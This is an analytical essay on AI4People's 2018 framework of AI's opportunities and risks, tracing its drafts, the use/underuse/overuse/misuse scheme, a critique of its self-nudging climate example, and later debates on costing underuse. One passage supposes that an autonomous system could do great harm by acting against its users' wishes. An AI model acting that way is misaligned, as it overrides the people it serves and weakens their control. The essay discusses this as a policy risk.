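# AI4People's 2018 framework on the opportunities and risks of AI for society

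## Where the framework came from

AI4People's 2018 framework describes four opportunities that artificial intelligence (AI) offers society. AI may help people realise themselves more fully, act more effectively, achieve more together and cooperate better. The corresponding risks are, respectively, that AI devalues human abilities, removes human responsibility, reduces human control and erodes people's power to shape their own lives. The framework also covers underuse, in which a society loses benefits because it uses too little AI for the wrong reasons, such as ignorance or badly designed regulation.

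This analysis opens *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, a paper by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) published in *Minds and Machines* on 26 November 2018. The paper then presents five ethical principles and 20 policy recommendations. Two of its thirteen authors, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, had already circulated most of the opening analysis that summer. In September, they and a third colleague published another version, which had five pairs of opportunity and risk instead of four.

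### The initiative and its committee

AI4People began as a project of Atomium, the Brussels-based European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy (Atomium-EISMD). According to the institute, the idea came out of a meeting between Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, and Atomium's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, at a 2017 conference on the next generation of the internet. The project was launched publicly at the European Parliament on 20 February 2018 (Atomium-EISMD, 2018).

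The launch report, Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People, Europe's first global forum on AI ethics, launches*, promised ethical guidelines, rather than new regulations, to help others design policies for a "good AI society". It also gave a commercial reason for the project, which was that multinational companies need one policy that holds across borders, while debates about the ethics of AI differ between Europe, China and the United States. More than 50 delegates from companies and civil society organisations attended the launch, and Atomium invited them to join a forum that would work on the framework with a committee of experts. Atomium-EISMD lists Audi, Elsevier, Fujitsu, Google, Meta (then Facebook), Intesa Sanpaolo, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft among the founding members.

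The framework was planned as the first product of three years' work. In its roadmap, Atomium-EISMD planned a white paper and a public consultation, then a charter for technology companies and, in June 2020, an "AI Kitemark" for ethically sound uses of AI.

AI4People's Scientific Committee had 12 members, including Floridi as chair. Nine worked at universities or public research bodies in Oxford, Paris, Umeå, Munich, Turin, Edinburgh, Leuven and Zurich. The other three worked in industry: Francesca Rossi at IBM Research (and the University of Padua), Monica Beltrametti at the Korean internet company Naver, and Patrice Chazerand at Digital Europe, a trade body for the digital technology industry. Atomium's launch report had described the members as coming from academia and civil society, but the published paper lists no campaigning or consumer group among their affiliations. Cowls, a researcher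 at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, served as rapporteur and co-wrote the paper with the 12 members.

The drafts count against the idea that the warning about underuse simply came from the forum's member companies. The warning appears almost word for word in Cowls and Floridi (2018), *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, which the two Oxford academics finished in June. In the preprint of the November paper, Floridi and colleagues thank the project's partners for their feedback and take sole responsibility for the contents. However, companies had been able to join the forum since February, so they could have influenced the warning before June.

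The project still exists as AI4People Institute, a non-profit registered in Belgium. The institute now describes the framework as the origin of the process that led to the European Union's AI Act, and says the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI "fully adopted" it. Both claims are the institute's own account of its importance. Some influence is plausible, because several members of the Scientific Committee also took part in the Commission's group, but this overlap makes it hard to tell whether the group adopted the framework or those members simply brought their own ideas to it.

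### AI as smart agency

The project took its definition of AI from the 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College, the event that many historians treat as the start of the field. It defines AI as any technology that deals with tasks that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Atomium-EISMD stresses that this definition is counterfactual. A program that beats every living player at the board game Go need not be intelligent, though a human who played that well would have to be.

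Atomium-EISMD describes AI as "a growing resource of interactive, autonomous, and self-learning agency". Agency here means the capacity to act and complete tasks, with or without understanding. Floridi had made the same distinction between acting and understanding three years earlier, using the example of a dishwasher, which washes dishes better than a person but doesn't think better than one. The November paper shortens the idea to "smart agency" and compares it to a reservoir that people can draw from.

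The definition also fixes what the framework leaves out. Because AI runs on data, it raises questions of consent, ownership, privacy and surveillance, but these arise wherever anyone collects data, so AI4People set them aside in order to concentrate on problems specific to AI as a form of agency. This explains something that would otherwise look like an oversight, namely that none of the four pairs concerns privacy. (Privacy returns later in the paper, among the ethical principles.)

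After the definition, Atomium-EISMD says that the most serious risk is that people may misuse or underuse their digital technologies, to the detriment of much of humanity and the planet, rather than "some sci-fi appearance of malevolent ultraintelligence". Floridi had written nearly the same sentence in his spring 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, but with "misuse" alone. The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse* quotes a later Floridi essay that changes "superintelligence" to "ultra-intelligence" but still names only misuse as the danger. AI4People added "or underuse", which extends the warning to what people fail to do with technology and puts the two failures on the same level. The executive summary of AI4People (2019), Atomium's White Paper edition of the framework, goes slightly further by calling underuse an "overarching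 risk", where the body of the text calls it "a broad risk".

In 2015 Floridi argued that ultraintelligence was logically possible but utterly implausible, since nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, and that worrying about it distracted rich societies from poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. That judgement rests on the engineering of 2015. The definition of AI does not support it, and in one respect gives some reason for concern. If AI needs neither intelligence nor consciousness to pose serious risks, as Atomium-EISMD itself insists, then an autonomous system might do great harm by acting against its users' wishes without being the kind of superintelligence Floridi ridiculed. The framework has no separate category for this risk. Floridi and colleagues sort harms by human intention, with accidental harm under "overuse" and deliberate harm under "misuse", and they group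 unpredicted behaviour by machines with accidental harm.

Similar terms were in use before 2018. Health care researchers had classified treatment failures as underuse, overuse or misuse since the 1990s. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Their "disuse" is close to AI4People's "underuse", but by "misuse" they meant relying on a machine too much, which AI4People would call "overuse". The November paper cites neither body of research, and the similar wording is not evidence that AI4People borrowed the terms.

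### From June to September: four pairs, then five

The Prolegomena, dated 19 June 2018, contains all four pairs, in the same order and mostly in the same sentences as the November text, along with the terms use, underuse, overuse and misuse. A footnote in the preprint by Floridi and colleagues refers readers to the earlier text, and their introduction credits the committee's joint work specifically with the recommendations at the end. The opening analysis is better read as the work of Cowls and Floridi, which the committee adopted and revised.

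Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, another Oxford philosopher, published *How AI can be a force for good* in *Science* on 24 August, between the two texts (Taddeo and Floridi 2018). They use the same definition of AI as agency and call the debate about a technological singularity, the supposed moment when machines outrun human control, an irresponsible distraction. They focus on two problems. The first is delegation, which raises the questions of which tasks people should hand to AI and who is responsible for the results when designers, developers, users and software have all contributed. They favour a model that holds every agent in such a system responsible, whatever each one intended. The second is influence. AI systems that users barely notice can predict their preferences and nudge them, as the Cambridge Analytica affair had shown in political campaigning. People can lose some of their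 ability to determine their own lives as a result.

The article also differs from the Prolegomena on regulation. Cowls and Floridi list heavy-handed or misconceived regulation among the causes of underuse, while Taddeo and Floridi warn that a failure to regulate AI ethically may lead people to reject it and miss its benefits. These positions are compatible, since both bad rules and a lack of rules could put people off AI. But someone who had read only the Prolegomena might think the concern about underuse was an argument against any regulation.

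The version with five pairs appeared in a publication for a festival of digital design, held at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London on 22 and 23 September 2018. The publication shared its name, "Artificially Intelligent", with a display at the festival. V&A's *Artificially Intelligent. Digital Design Weekend 2018* (2018) advertised free copies for visitors and listed Cowls on a panel about AI and ethics. *The challenges and opportunities of ethical AI*, which Cowls, Floridi and Taddeo wrote for the publication, gives the same four pairs in slightly shorter form and adds a fifth, on making society more resilient without escalating conflict between nations.

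The opportunity in the fifth pair is security. AI can check critical systems for weaknesses and patch them, analyse threats quickly, and counter an attack by exploiting vulnerabilities in the attacker's systems. Cowls and colleagues see two dangers. The first is escalation. AI could make counter-operations more aggressive, the other side could respond in kind, and the exchange could grow until it threatens the infrastructure that the defence was supposed to protect. They propose using AI to deter attacks instead. The second danger is loss of control, because systems that are everywhere, interact with one another and act very fast become steadily harder to supervise. They call for rules to be introduced soon to keep responses proportionate and targets legitimate.

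Neither text gives a reason for the fifth pair's absence from the AI4People paper. Cowls and colleagues mention AI4People as one initiative among several and do not cite the Prolegomena, and the November paper does not cite the museum essay. The dates do not settle which version came first. The museum essay shares the June wording where the November text differs, but an essay published in September could have been written before or after the text of 19 June. One guess is that Taddeo contributed the pair, since it draws on one of her articles about deterrence in cyberspace and she did not sit on AI4People's committee.

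The Prolegomena and the November paper both maintain that there are four opportunities because human dignity and flourishing have four fundamental points: who people can become, what they can do, what they can achieve and how they can interact. The five-pair version in the museum essay weakens this claim and had to leave the argument out. The third pair already includes transport and logistics, which are conditions of flourishing in the same sense as security, so security can't be excluded for being a condition rather than a part of it. Limiting the list to four therefore looks like a decision about scope. As a result, the November paper mentions international conflict only among the motives for misuse and its examples, and no longer includes the idea that a well-meant defence might itself start an escalation.

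### What changed by November

The committee left the structure of the June text alone and changed its wording in places, mostly in the first and fourth pairs.

| Passage | June 2018 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk set against self-realisation | Devaluing human "skills" | Devaluing human "abilities" |
| What is wrong with the loss of old skills | Its pace | Its pace, and the unequal distribution of costs and benefits |
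| Remedies | Close study, perhaps a universal basic income | The same, and solidarity between generations |
| Alternative to engineering the climate | "Engineering society" | "Designing societal frameworks" |
| Person who does not buy chocolate | Needs to be on a diet | Had earlier chosen to be on a diet |
| Self-nudging | "The best form of nudging" | The best form, "and the only one that preserves autonomy" |

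The new heading replaces "skills" with the broader term "abilities". An ability can be a capacity that nobody has yet developed, whereas a skill is something a person has trained and an employer may pay for. Cowls and Floridi had already defined self-realisation in terms of both, so the new heading fits their definition better, but the paragraph beneath it is still about jobs and professional skills in medicine and aviation.

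The addition on distribution matters more. A slower transition would be enough if pace were the only problem, but Floridi and colleagues now also object to unfair distribution, and a gradual change can still leave one group with the losses and another with the gains. Their new remedy, solidarity between "those disadvantaged today and those advantaged tomorrow", addresses only unfairness across time. Tomorrow's winners are not yet there to pay, so some public body would presumably have to borrow on their behalf. For unfairness among people alive now, the text still has only the tentative mention of a basic income that it had in June.

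The remaining edits concern an example about climate change, in which an algorithmic system helps a society cut its emissions. A new phrase replaces "engineering society", which invited an obvious objection, but the proposal is unchanged. The substantive change concerns consent. Self-nudging means arranging one's surroundings in advance so that one acts as one has already chosen to. The June example was faulty because a person may need a diet without having chosen one. The November text puts the choice first and adds a second example, setting an alarm clock.

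It then makes the much stronger claim that no other nudging preserves autonomy. This may come from the *Science* article, which raises concerns about self-determination and whose opening lines the November introduction certainly echoes. The climate example has trouble meeting this standard. Someone who sets an alarm clock nudges only themselves, but when a majority adopts a system to steer everyone's emissions, other people are nudging those who voted against it. By the paper's new standard, the system does not preserve those voters' autonomy.

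## What the November 2018 paper argues

Floridi and colleagues take it as certain that AI will have a major impact on society. They ask who will bring about that impact, how, where and when, and organise their answers around four opportunities, one for each of their four points of human dignity and flourishing.

| Point of human flourishing | Opportunity | Risk | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
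| Who people can become | Self-realisation | Devaluing human abilities | Washing machines, medical diagnosis, aviation |
| What people can do | Greater human agency | Removing human responsibility | Self-driving cars, parole, credit |
| What people can achieve | Greater individual and societal capabilities | Reducing human control | Curing disease, transport, logistics |
| How people can interact with each other and the world | Societal cohesion | Eroding human self-determination | Climate change |

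They do not derive the four points from a theory of dignity, and the points overlap. A doctor who diagnoses better with AI could be an example of agency or of capabilities, since capabilities cover individuals as well as societies. Autonomy also appears in two of the points, because the self-realisation they have in mind is "autonomous" and the last pair is about self-determination. This matters little if the list is a checklist, but it is a further reason to doubt that there must be exactly four points.

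### Use, underuse, overuse and misuse

The "wrong reasons" for underusing AI include fear, ignorance and misplaced concern. The motives are usually good, but the result may be heavy-handed regulation, too little investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, and people then miss out on benefits they could have had.

Floridi and colleagues give one list of causes for both overuse of AI, which does harm by accident, and misuse, which does harm on purpose. The causes are misaligned incentives, greed, adversarial geopolitics and malicious intent, and they do not say which lead to overuse and which to misuse. Malicious intent can only lead to misuse, but misaligned incentives could easily lead to overuse, for instance if a company earns a fee for each decision it automates and so automates too many. Their examples of malicious use range from email scams to cyberwarfare.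 They add that fear of overuse or misuse may lead people to underuse AI.

The phrase "the wrong reasons" implies that there are also right reasons for not using AI, but the paper contains no test for telling them apart. If a parole board rejects software because nobody can explain its scores, the paper's definition alone isn't enough to determine whether that is underuse or prudence.

Floridi and colleagues also give "use" a special meaning, stating that they treat it as synonymous with good innovation and positive applications. The claim that using AI fosters human nature therefore cannot be false, because any harmful application is classified under another heading. The scheme sorts outcomes that someone has already judged, so it cannot show that AI does more good than harm. It would look the same if most applications were harmful. Floridi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they call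 the overall picture "mixed".

An application that brings both benefit and harm is a harder problem. Suppose a diagnostic program finds more tumours but also leaves radiologists out of practice. It counts as use in one respect and overuse in another, and the four terms don't help a hospital decide whether to buy it.

AI4People's summary also treats underuse differently from the other failures. It pairs each opportunity with a risk that may come from overuse or misuse, but counts underuse as a single loss across all four opportunities. The paper therefore describes four distinct ways in which too much AI can hurt people, but never specifies what people would lose under each heading from too little. Those losses can differ greatly, as a delayed cure differs from an hour of avoidable housework. Anyone who wants to weigh underuse against, say, the loss of human control has to work out the losses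 from underuse themselves.

### Self-realisation and human abilities

Self-realisation means people flourishing according to their own interests, abilities, aspirations and life projects. The washing machine freed people, particularly women, from the drudgery of housework. If AI similarly takes over other mundane tasks, people may gain time for culture, learning, socialising and more interesting work.

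The comparison works well for chores and less well for jobs. Someone who buys a washing machine keeps the hours it saves, but when an employer automates an employee's tasks, the employee may lose both the hours and the wage, and the employer decides what to do with the saving. Floridi and colleagues allow for this by objecting to the pace and unfairness of the change, though they do not count the obsolescence of old skills as a risk in itself.

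The paper then describes two kinds of damage. For individuals, a job often supports identity, self-esteem and social standing, so losing it can hurt even someone who suffers no severe economic harm. For society, deskilling in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation is dangerous because the AI may malfunction or be attacked when people no longer know how to take over.

The aviation example does not fit the framework's account of the risk, which blames the pace of change and the unequal distribution of gains rather than the loss of old skills. If pilots lose the ability to fly by hand over thirty years rather than five, their passengers are no safer on the day the automation fails. Sharing the gains more fairly would not protect them either, because the danger comes from the loss of the skill itself.

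The remedies have a similar gap. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, would replace some lost earnings. But the point about identity and self-esteem was that redundancy does harm apart from the lost income, and a payment does not keep a radiologist's skills in practice. Regular work without the machine might, but the opening analysis does not mention it.

### Agency and responsibility

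AI may do for human intelligence what engines did for muscle, letting people do "more, better, and faster". Floridi and colleagues conclude that the more people share in this extra capacity, the better societies will be. They therefore consider responsibility essential, including responsibility for what sort of AI people develop, how they use it, and whether they share the benefits with everyone.

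The corresponding risk is that nobody takes responsibility. One cause is a bad social and political framework. Another is a "black box" mentality, in which people regard AI decision-making systems as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond human control. The risk applies to deaths caused by autonomous vehicles and to more ordinary cases, such as automated decisions about parole or creditworthiness.

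These cases show the limits of the engine comparison. An engine supplies power, but the driver still chooses the destination. A system that scores prisoners for parole takes over part of the decision.

Calling the black box a "mentality" also suggests that the problem is people's attitude, and that they could understand these systems if they tried. But later in the paper, Floridi and colleagues say that the workings of AI are often invisible or unintelligible to all but, at best, the most expert observers. If so, a change of attitude will not be enough. Their fifth ethical principle, explicability, separates the question of how a system works from the question of who is responsible for the way it works. A bank can then be liable for its credit decisions even if it cannot explain them. This is only a partial solution, because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal still needs to know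 the reasons for it.

Floridi and colleagues' most ambitious claim about agency is that people who delegate some of it to autonomous systems need not end up with less, and may end up with more. In support, they point to "distributed morality" in systems made up of people, such as peer-to-peer lending, and cite Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013), which has a chapter on the subject.

The idea is easier to follow in an earlier article, *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012), which starts with a puzzle about knowledge. One person knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they do. Floridi argues that morality can work in the same way, with many actions that are too slight to count as good or bad on their own combining to pass a threshold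 and make a moral difference. One of his examples is a credit card from the Co-operative Bank in Britain, which gave a charity 25p for every £100 a customer spent. These donations, together with payments for opening and using accounts, brought Oxfam about £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Another example is peer-to-peer lending, in which a website connects lenders directly with borrowers and many modest loans add up to real help.

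Such systems need what Floridi calls a facilitating framework, a set of conditions like trust, transparency and reliability that make good actions more likely. The 2018 paper proposes building these frameworks into the functions that people delegate to AI, to "amplify and strengthen shared moral systems".

Floridi is more guarded in the 2012 article, where he warns that a facilitating framework is not necessarily good in itself, since a society of Nazi fanatics could also enjoy high levels of trust and reliability. He compares the framework to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality. What an AI system amplifies would therefore depend on the values people bring to it. The November paper addresses this only through the condition that the systems be designed "effectively".

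Peer-to-peer lending also doesn't show much about delegation, because the lenders still decide to lend and the website only extends their reach. A parole board that relies on a score gives up part of a decision it used to make, and the prisoner gains nothing from the hours the board saves. When Floridi and colleagues discuss autonomy as an ethical principle, they describe a balance between the decision-making power people retain and the power they delegate, which sounds rather zero-sum. The two passages are compatible if one distinguishes a single decision from a whole life. A person who lets software handle the bills loses control of them but may gain time for choices that matter more to them. Whether that trade is good depends on what the person gave up.

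Distributed morality concerns results that no individual brought about, and Floridi writes in 2012 of "non-individual responsibilities". So the evidence that agency can grow through delegation comes from the sort of system in which it is hard to say who is responsible, and the absence of responsibility is the risk that this pair was meant to avoid. Taddeo and Floridi's proposal to hold every agent in such a system responsible would be one answer, but the opening analysis does not include it.

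### Capabilities and control

The third opportunity is about what people can achieve together. Floridi and colleagues mention preventing and curing diseases, optimising transport and logistics, distributing resources more fairly or efficiently, and consuming more sustainably. AI may improve coordination, which would make more ambitious goals possible. They expect the risks to be in proportion to this power.

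AI4People describes the loss of control in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system acts and someone checks the result. A person in the loop takes part in the process, while a person on the loop supervises it without taking part. In the last stage, called "post loop", people can only deal with errors and harms that have already arisen.

Floridi and colleagues warn that as people delegate more and more functions to AI, the harms of losing oversight and skills may accumulate and become entrenched. Suppose a hospital automates its orders for medicines. At first a pharmacist approves every order, but the software does well, so the pharmacist switches to watching a summary. The summary is nearly always fine, and in time nobody watches it closely. When the system underestimates demand for a drug, staff find out only when the shelf is empty, and by then the hospital may have no one who knows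 how to place the orders by hand.

This is probably the clearest mechanism in the paper, but the advice that follows from it is much vaguer. People should not delegate "in the wrong way", and important decisions should remain at least partly subject to human supervision. The opening analysis does not specify which decisions are important, and it ends with a call for a balance between ambition and control.

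In their discussion of autonomy, Floridi and colleagues propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and can in principle take back any they have handed over. Their example is a pilot who switches off the autopilot and regains full control of the aircraft.

The pilot is an awkward example of human override, because the paper also uses aviation to illustrate deskilling in its first pair of opportunity and risk. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly by hand can still switch off the autopilot, but doing so is of no use without that skill, and the paper never connects the override to the risk of deskilling.

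Floridi and colleagues also allow people to give up control where "overriding reasons, such as efficacy" outweigh the loss. As systems improve, however, efficacy will favour delegation in more and more cases. Each delegation may be sensible, and easy to reverse on its own, but a hospital that has made fifty cannot realistically go back. Under the paper's model, people judge each delegation separately, although the danger it describes is cumulative.

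The paper also acknowledges that the capacity to decide is not equally distributed across society. In a hospital, for example, patients live with the results when managers choose to delegate tasks to AI.

### Cohesion and self-determination

Floridi and colleagues argue that AI, with its capacity to handle large amounts of data, can help people coordinate on global problems such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance, nuclear proliferation and fundamentalism. They say these problems have high "coordination complexity", meaning that nobody can solve them unless all the stakeholders design and own the solutions together and cooperate to carry them out.

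The paper develops the example of climate change, describing an algorithmic system for cutting emissions. In response to the concern that this system would manipulate people, the paper argues that a society would choose it for itself rather than have it imposed from outside. The paper therefore considers it a form of self-nudging, compatible with autonomy.

The alarm clock is a good example of what they mean. A nurse who has to get up at five knows she will want to stay in bed, so she sets an alarm the night before. She chooses the aim and the method, she is the one the alarm wakes, and she can turn it off. In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) explain why arrangements like hers leave autonomy intact. No one else alters her surroundings in a way that bypasses her deliberation. She understands how the alarm will affect her and decides how hard it will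 be to undo. They also note that self-nudgers can even put strict limits on themselves without curbing anyone else's liberty.

Suppose a country with ten million voters holds a referendum on an algorithmic system to cut emissions. The system would lower the default temperature of home heating, list trains above flights on travel sites, and send each household reminders timed to have the greatest effect. Six million people vote for it and four million against.

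For the six million voters, the system is partly like the nurse's alarm clock. The nurse knows when her alarm will ring, but these voters approved only a general scheme, and the software then picks messages and times they have never seen. Reijula and Hertwig say self-nudging requires awareness of how one's surroundings affect one's behaviour, which many of the six million would lack.

The system fails to preserve the autonomy of the four million people in the outvoted minority, because they are not nudging themselves. The vote still constrains them less than a ban would, since a nudge leaves every option open and they can still turn up the heating or book a flight.

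Political theorists know this problem from arguments about constitutions. Some have compared a constitution to the ropes of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster took a similar view in 1979, when he suggested that periodic elections might be a way for the electorate to bind itself. Elster (2000) reports in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* that he had come to think it closer to the truth that people in politics try to bind others, and he points out that Ulysses also stopped his rowers' ears with wax. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage quoted by Rothwell (2025) in *Ulysses Rebound*, he warns against treating collectivities as if they were "individuals writ large", as the step from the alarm clock to the climate system does.

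Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, replies to a version of this objection from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that Ulysses is one man while a community consists of many people who disagree in good faith. Kis accepts the difference but denies that it defeats the case for precommitment. He argues that people with conflicting interests need a common procedure for making decisions, and that even perfectly rational people have reason to commit themselves to one, because they can't act as a group without it. Citizens who lose a vote may still be partners in governing themselves, provided that citizens ultimately control their officials and the laws treat everyone with equal concern and respect.

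This is a reasonable defence of holding the referendum and acting on the result, but it gives less support to the claim about autonomy. Kis is defending institutions such as representative government and judicial review. If he is right, a community can govern itself while overruling some of its members. But outvoted citizens may owe a tax without having imposed it on themselves in the way the nurse imposed her alarm on herself. Floridi and colleagues need to show that these citizens impose the system on themselves too, because they recommend it as a self-imposed choice.

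For the same reason, they cannot easily borrow Rothwell's answer. Rothwell calls the objection the "binding-others problem" and argues that both sides of the constitutional debate mistakenly believe that a real commitment must be one that people have imposed on themselves. Without that belief, a society might be committed to cutting emissions whether or not every member had agreed, but the alarm-clock argument depends on that belief.

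The November paper contains no direct reply to the outvoted four million. Its nearest equivalent is the requirement that all stakeholders co-design and co-own the solutions. If everyone agreed, there would be no minority, but unanimity on climate policy is hard to imagine within one country, let alone between countries. Floridi and colleagues also recommend public consultation that leads to the joint creation of policies and rules. That could improve the system and shrink the minority, but would not eliminate it.

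Making the system voluntary would solve the problem of autonomy, since each household that signed up would be choosing to be nudged. It would also bring back the coordination problem, because the households with the highest emissions could stay out. A possible compromise comes from Floridi, one of the paper's authors, who argued in an earlier article (2016) that design can respect people's choices if it changes only the information they have and not the structure of their options. Such a system might tell every household what it emits without setting any defaults. That would be easier to justify to the people who voted against it, but there is little reason to expect information alone to cut emissions drastically.

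Floridi and colleagues also fear that people will change their behaviour, in unplanned and unwanted ways, to fit the routines that make automation work. AI may also nudge people relentlessly without anyone intending it. Self-nudging does not protect against this, because it depends on people first choosing how they want to be nudged. A worker, for example, may gradually adopt habits that suit a scheduling program without deciding to, and perhaps without noticing.

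### From the analysis to the recommendations

The rest of the paper is about how to avoid both misuse and underuse. Floridi and colleagues argue that obeying the law is necessary but not enough, and that an ethical approach gives organisations a "dual advantage" because they can spot opportunities that society will welcome and avoid costly mistakes that are legal but that the public will reject. Ethics is also supposed to reduce underuse, since organisations that are less afraid of mistakes should pass up fewer good options. Floridi and colleagues condense 47 principles from six existing documents into five. Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice come from medical ethics, and they add explicability. Some of the 20 recommendations address questions that the opening analysis left vague. One is that policymakers should assess, with public participation, which tasks and decisions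 people should not delegate to AI at all, which at least gives someone the job of deciding what counts as important in the third pair. Another is to create a European AI Adjustment Fund, modelled on the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, to smooth the move into new kinds of jobs. The fund is a more concrete answer to unemployment than the passing reference to a basic income, but it doesn't solve the problem of pilots getting out of practice either.

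## Underuse of AI: how the idea was taken up and disputed after 2018

### The backlash against genetically modified crops

Floridi and colleagues give only one historical example of how a society might come to underuse a technology, the public backlash against genetically modified (GM) crops. They mention it in passing and cite Imperial College London's written evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI. Rutland's summary of that evidence for the college, *Imperial gives evidence to Lords' AI committee*, does not mention GM crops. According to the summary, Imperial wanted academics and companies to explain the likely effects of AI better, so that people would know it could support jobs as well as replace them. Imperial also wanted every student to leave education able to understand data, and more work on the ethics of AI in job applications, vehicles and weapons.

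The comparison also appeared in the press at the time. Sample (2017) reported in the Guardian article *Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn* that researchers thought AI urgently needed more oversight. There, the fear of a backlash was an argument for regulation, whereas Floridi and colleagues list both a backlash and heavy-handed regulation as things that hold AI back.

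The rejection of GM crops counts as underuse in Floridi and colleagues' sense only if people lost something by it and rejected the crops for bad reasons. Floridi and colleagues do not estimate the loss, and experts disagree about the reasons. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Science and Technology Select Committee report on GM*, Paul Nurse, then president of the Royal Society, complained that "myths and misinformation" too often hampered the debate. British social scientists had reached a different view years earlier. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) lists "inaccurate characterisation of public perceptions" among the problems. According to Times Higher Education's *Listen to public, GM experts told*, researchers in the programme found that the public had "a sophisticated grasp of the main issues" and that its concerns were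 cultural, ethical and political as well as scientific.

Both views could be right about different people. Some shoppers may have believed myths about GM food. Others may have accepted that a GM tomato was safe to eat but refused it because they didn't want a few companies to control the seed supply. Better information would not have changed their minds. Anyone who calls their refusal underuse has to argue that their reason is bad, which is much harder than correcting a mistake about safety.

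### Underuse in the European Parliament

Four months after the November paper, the European Parliament's research service presented the idea to members in a briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019). The briefing listed "unnecessary underuse" as the first challenge and linked to the Prolegomena, Cowls and Floridi's June 2018 draft. A longer study from June 2020, *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), cited the same draft for the point that underuse could add up to substantial opportunity costs. Both documents are background material, and the study carries a notice that its opinions are not Parliament's official position.

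Boucher borrowed the term "underuse" from AI4People but changed its meaning. For AI4People, underuse is always for the wrong reasons, while Boucher distinguishes between inadvertent and deliberate underuse and thinks the deliberate kind may be justified. Underuse is inadvertent if, say, Europe's fragmented markets leave its developers with less data than their American and Chinese competitors. It is deliberate if a government restricts the transfer of medical records or imposes a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Boucher thinks the losses from such limits may be worth accepting for ethical reasons, and a country may even recover them later if people trust the resulting tools more. He therefore needs the word "unnecessary" to distinguish unjustified underuse from the justified kind.

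He also rejects the "deficit model", the theory that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it. He argues that opposition usually comes from a lack of control over the outcome, and that repeating good news while ignoring problems can harden opposition. He saw little public opposition to AI in 2019 and suggested an explanation that weakens the comparison with GM crops. Protesters can target a field or a nuclear power station, but AI is spread through phones, businesses and public services, so people who dislike it may feel unable to opt out. If they can't opt out, their dislike is less likely to lead to underuse.

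In September 2020 the European Parliament published *Artificial intelligence threats and opportunities*, a web page for general readers. It called underuse "a major threat" that could mean poor implementation of the EU's Green Deal, economic stagnation and a loss of competitive advantage. The page does not name AI4People, though its explanation of fragmented digital markets is close to Boucher's.

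The European Parliament used "overuse" to mean investing in AI that proves useless, or applying AI to tasks for which it is unsuited, such as explaining complex social issues. AI4People uses the word for accidental harm. The two meanings overlap when an unsuitable system hurts someone, but a city that buys a useless chatbot has overused AI in Parliament's sense even if the only result is wasted money.

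The losses on Parliament's page also differ from those in the 2018 paper, which are about human dignity and flourishing. In the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), a resolution that passed by 495 votes to 34, members worried that the EU had fallen behind China and the United States. That may be a good reason for concern, especially if other countries set the technical standards, but it is weak evidence of underuse because competitive advantage is relative. If both rivals spent heavily on AI that helped nobody, Europe could fall behind them without its citizens missing any benefit.

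### Putting a price on underuse

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at Turin and a member of AI4People's committee, has tried to estimate the opportunity cost of underuse. *The underuse of AI in the health sector* (Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that underuse exists and defines this cost as the gains in productivity and quality that a health system misses by using too little AI, minus the cost of buying and maintaining the technology.

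The causes they list include complicated procurement rules, doctors' worries about liability, fear of losing jobs to machines, and conspiracy theories. In a 2019 survey of French university hospitals that they quote, 81% considered AI a very important subject, but 24% said it was not really a priority. Those 24% could have been reluctant to use AI, or could have had more urgent problems.

They also count mistrust of "black boxes" among the wrong reasons for avoiding AI. Yet in the same passage they warn that the most powerful models lack robustness, so a small change in the input can produce a completely different result, which could be fatal in medicine. This gives doctors a good reason to distrust such models.

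Pagallo and colleagues suggest that underuse of AI in health care may cost Italy 1 to 2% of its gross domestic product (GDP). They cite Pagallo's 2022 book, *Il dovere alla salute*, but show no calculation. They put Italy's public health spending at around 9% of GDP, so the loss would equal roughly 11 to 22% of that spending, although some of the loss falls on people outside the health service, through wasted journeys, traffic and pollution. The article also quotes an American estimate of 15 cents in opportunity costs for every dollar spent on reimbursing outpatient visits, but that estimate is for medical care in general, not AI. Pagallo and colleagues say that research on the cost of AI underuse is in its infancy, and they expect the cost to vary between countries and branches of medicine.

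A larger problem is that Pagallo and colleagues' definition has no separate term for the harm AI might do. In an invented example, a group of hospitals could buy a program that helps emergency departments decide which patients to treat first. It would bring gains worth €10 million a year and cost €6 million a year to buy and run, so by that definition the hospitals would lose €4 million a year by turning it down.

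Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the program fails badly, and that a failure would do €100 million of harm. The expected harm is €5 million a year, which is more than the €4 million gain, so the hospitals are right to refuse. If the chance of failure were below 4%, the expected harm would be less than the gain, and refusing would again be a mistake.

| Chance of a failure each year | Expected harm | Net value of using the program |
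|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €4 million gain |
| 3% | €3 million | €1 million gain |
| 4% | €4 million | Nothing gained or lost |
| 5% | €5 million | €1 million loss |

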